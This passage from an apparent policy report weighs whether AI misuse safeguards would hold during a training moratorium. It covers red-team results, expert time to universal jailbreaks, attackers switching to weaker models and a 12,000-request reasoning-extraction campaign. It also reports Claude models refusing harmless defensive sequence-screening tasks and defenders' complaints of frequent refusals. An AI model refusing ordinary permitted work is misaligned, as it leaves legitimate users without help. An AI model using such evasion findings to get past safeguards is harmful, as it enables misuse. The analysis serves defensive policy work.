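| System | Model it guarded | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
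|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the last system and no universal jailbreak. But these counts are too small to prove that it is stronger than the first. At the first system's rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

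The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 tests to 0.05%. In the later comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a reduction of about a third. Using less computation matters during a pause because a developer can then afford to run classifiers on old and less profitable models too.

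Even an attacker who jailbreaks a model may get poorer help from it. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 49% and 32% under two jailbreaks. An attacker who loses that much of the model's ability might do better with an open-weight model that has no safeguards, in which case the hosted model contributes nothing to leakage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

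### How long experts need

AISI measures how long its experts take to get past a system's safeguards. It tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first system, while experts needed more than seven hours to get past the safeguards on the second and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

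The roughly 40-fold increase shows how quickly protection can improve when companies add layers of safeguards. But AISI compared different models, so the result doesn't show that a company could improve one frozen model by the same amount. Seven hours is only a working day for an expert, and a government programme could easily spend that long. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its report.

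Safeguards against other kinds of misuse have generally been weaker than those against biological misuse. AISI suggests this is partly because developers can more easily block a subject that has few harmless uses. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, because a defender looking for a flaw sends much the same requests as an attacker.

### Restricting Astra's hacking functions

Developers can more easily tell attackers from defenders if they check who the user is. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it kept the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* limits the programme to authorised defensive work on systems that the user owns, operates or has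 explicit permission to test.

OpenAI has also used this approach with a model already in service. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after many had complained of frequent refusals. A government could therefore ask for separate public and restricted versions of existing models during a moratorium. Removing functions that customers already use would be harder than withholding new ones, since some customers will have built products that depend on the existing functions.

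Restricting access also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra's limits prevent some legitimate work on repairing flaws. A company or hospital outside the programme would have to find its flaws with weaker tools, while an attacker who got past the safeguards could use the full model.

Protection could also weaken during a pause. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that it planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for defenders. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore has good commercial and defensive reasons to admit more organisations. But each new member also has credentials that criminals could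 steal, as ShinyHunters affiliates stole their victims' API keys. A moratorium that relied on restricted access would need rules on how fast a developer could widen that access.

### Movement to less protected models

Zhipu's failed attempt to distil Fable's hacking skills gives some evidence of how safeguards affect a capable adversary outside a test. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

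This suggests that Fable's safeguards made a difference, because Zhipu had the staff and money to persist but chose a different model. However, this is a single case, and it rests on Anthropic's account of a competitor's motives. Copying a model's skills also requires many more successful answers than a single attack does, so an attacker who needed only one exploit might have kept trying.

The case also shows that the benefit is limited when only one developer improves its safeguards. Zhipu still got answers to its hacking exercises from the other company's model. Similarly, the influenza researcher in Anthropic's biological cases used weaker Claude models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work.

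Even models from one company can respond very differently. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often each refused to engage:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

The task was defensive, so refusing to look at a toxin was not necessarily the right response. Still, Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. This suggests a developer could make some models refuse far fewer harmless requests without losing much protection. Haiku 4.5 would have provided no barrier of this kind.

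In the formula for leakage, g is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. If attackers can choose between models, g depends on the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose. Suppose two hosted models are equally useful to an attacker, and safeguards stop 99 of 100 attempts on the first and 50 of 100 on the second. Informed attackers will use the second, so g is 0.5. If the first developer improves its safeguards to stop 999 of 1,000 attempts, g does not change. If the second developer improves its safeguards to stop 99 of 100, g falls to 0.01.

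A government would gain more from a minimum safeguard standard for every capable hosted model than from perfecting the best-protected one. A moratorium would help because the list of models would change more slowly and slower companies would have time to catch up. The government could require developers to retire any model that did not meet the standard, but this would prevent little misuse if an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards stayed on sale elsewhere.

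### Attackers can study a fixed target too

A moratorium also gives attackers more time with the same models. In the public demonstration of Anthropic's classifiers, nobody got the model to answer all the questions until the sixth day. Anthropic describes a developer that tried more than 12,000 requests in different forms to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger distillation campaign.

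Whether time favours attackers or defenders depends largely on how quickly defenders discover and repair each weakness. Suppose that attackers need T days on average to find a new universal jailbreak after the last repair, and that the developer takes R days to notice and repair it. The share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is

R ÷ (T + R).

If attackers take 60 days after each repair to find the next weakness, a developer that repairs weaknesses in 3 days has one open about 5% of the time, and a developer that takes 30 days has one open a third of the time. If the developer repairs nothing, the first jailbreak works for the rest of the pause. The argument that safeguards will improve during the pause also assumes that each repair makes the next weakness harder to find, but attackers' methods may improve enough to offset this.

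Evidence suggests that developers can repair weaknesses in deployed models. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities and led to repairs. OpenAI says it has a round-the-clock response team and tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. With no new models to prepare, the same staff could spend more time on the existing ones.

Testers report the weaknesses they find, but a criminal or an intelligence service would keep them secret, so a weakness could go unrepaired for months. For biological weapons, even a short delay could be serious, because a user who obtained the instructions would still have them after the repair.

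Automation may shorten the time needed to find a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside their reward programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in their comparison. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The lack of a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's January results was therefore weak evidence that the defence would hold throughout a long pause.

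### Protections that arrive with new models

Some recent safeguard improvements came with new models, so a pause might prevent more of them. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards "with each successive launch" since February 2026. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of this improvement is in the model's parameters. OpenAI used new training techniques to make Astra more resistant to jailbreaks and, according to its safety overview, trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. OpenAI would have to train Sol further to give it the same behaviour, and might not get the whole improvement, since an older model may respond less well to the same training.

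Protections around the model are easier to transfer. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, did not depend on a new model. Anthropic first deployed them with a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, as *Exstill* (2026) recounts, but had already tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues later tried their newest system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have to train a separate probe for each model because it reads that model's internal activity, but during a moratorium they would do this only once per model, apart from updates.

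Defences against distillation also depend only partly on the model. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for detecting distillation when it launched Fable 5, and Claude now gives customers summaries of its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Attempts to extract that reasoning commonly involve such changes.

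Preserved thinking appears to rely mainly on API rules, so Anthropic could probably extend it to older models. This may be difficult because some customers' existing software edits earlier messages for ordinary reasons, which could explain why the restriction applies to new accounts. During a long pause, Anthropic could give these customers time to change their software and then apply the rule to everyone.

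A moratorium would still cut off new small models, which are one source of better safeguards. The two latest systems use a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer than Opus 4, the model that one of those systems guarded. Replacing an older classifier and using more efficient software together cut the cost by two-thirds. Under a moratorium, developers would have to find such savings in software and training data.

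### An exemption for safety training

A strict ban on training would forbid much of the work that the hopeful argument depends on, because classifiers and probes are themselves trained models. Developers could still change account rules and adjust the settings of existing classifiers, but they could not train a classifier to recognise a new attack. The protection would then resemble Anthropic's public demonstration, in which the classifiers stayed the same while attackers kept learning.

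The limits in the MIRI draft treaty would allow the training of small classifiers. Training a hypothetical classifier with 8 billion active parameters on a billion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the amount that the draft allows without approval. Refusal training for the main model could exceed that amount. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, training on 20 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²² operations and need the inspectors' consent. An exemption therefore matters most for training the deployed model itself.

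An exemption could have separate rules for each kind of work:

- **Classifiers and probes.** Developers may train them without approval up to a set size, provided that the finished system only labels content and customers cannot use it as a general model.
- **Refusal training.** Developers may retrain a deployed model if they give inspectors the training data and keep the old version for comparison. Both versions must take the same capability tests with classifiers switched off and the same scaffolding. The developer may not deploy the new version if it does better by more than a set margin.
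- **Urgent repairs.** Developers may deploy a small repair at once and submit the evidence within a few days, since waiting for approval would leave a known weakness open.

The capability tests are necessary because developers use the same methods to teach refusals and skills. Without the tests, a company could describe almost any improvement as safety work. The rules would also have to account for models that become more useful only because they refuse less. OpenAI says Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol while making fewer unnecessary refusals. If inspectors scored every earlier refusal as a failure, the drop in refusals would look like a new skill, so they would also need to compare versions on tasks that neither refuses.

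Automated red-teaming raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI uses automated attackers to find weaknesses in its models, but a system trained to break safeguards could be dangerous if stolen. The exemption could let developers use existing models for this work but require approval to train stronger attackers. That would somewhat slow the discovery of weaknesses, but it would also make safety work less likely to produce better hacking models.

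### Models that nobody can repair

None of these protections helps much with an open-weight model, because users can cheaply remove its refusals and the developer cannot fix copies they have already downloaded. AISI has seen early evidence that filtering harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but this does not help with models that have already been released.

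Safeguards on hosted models can still keep attackers from using abilities that open-weight models lack. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. If open-weight developers kept training during a halt, they would shorten that period no matter how well other companies protected their existing models.
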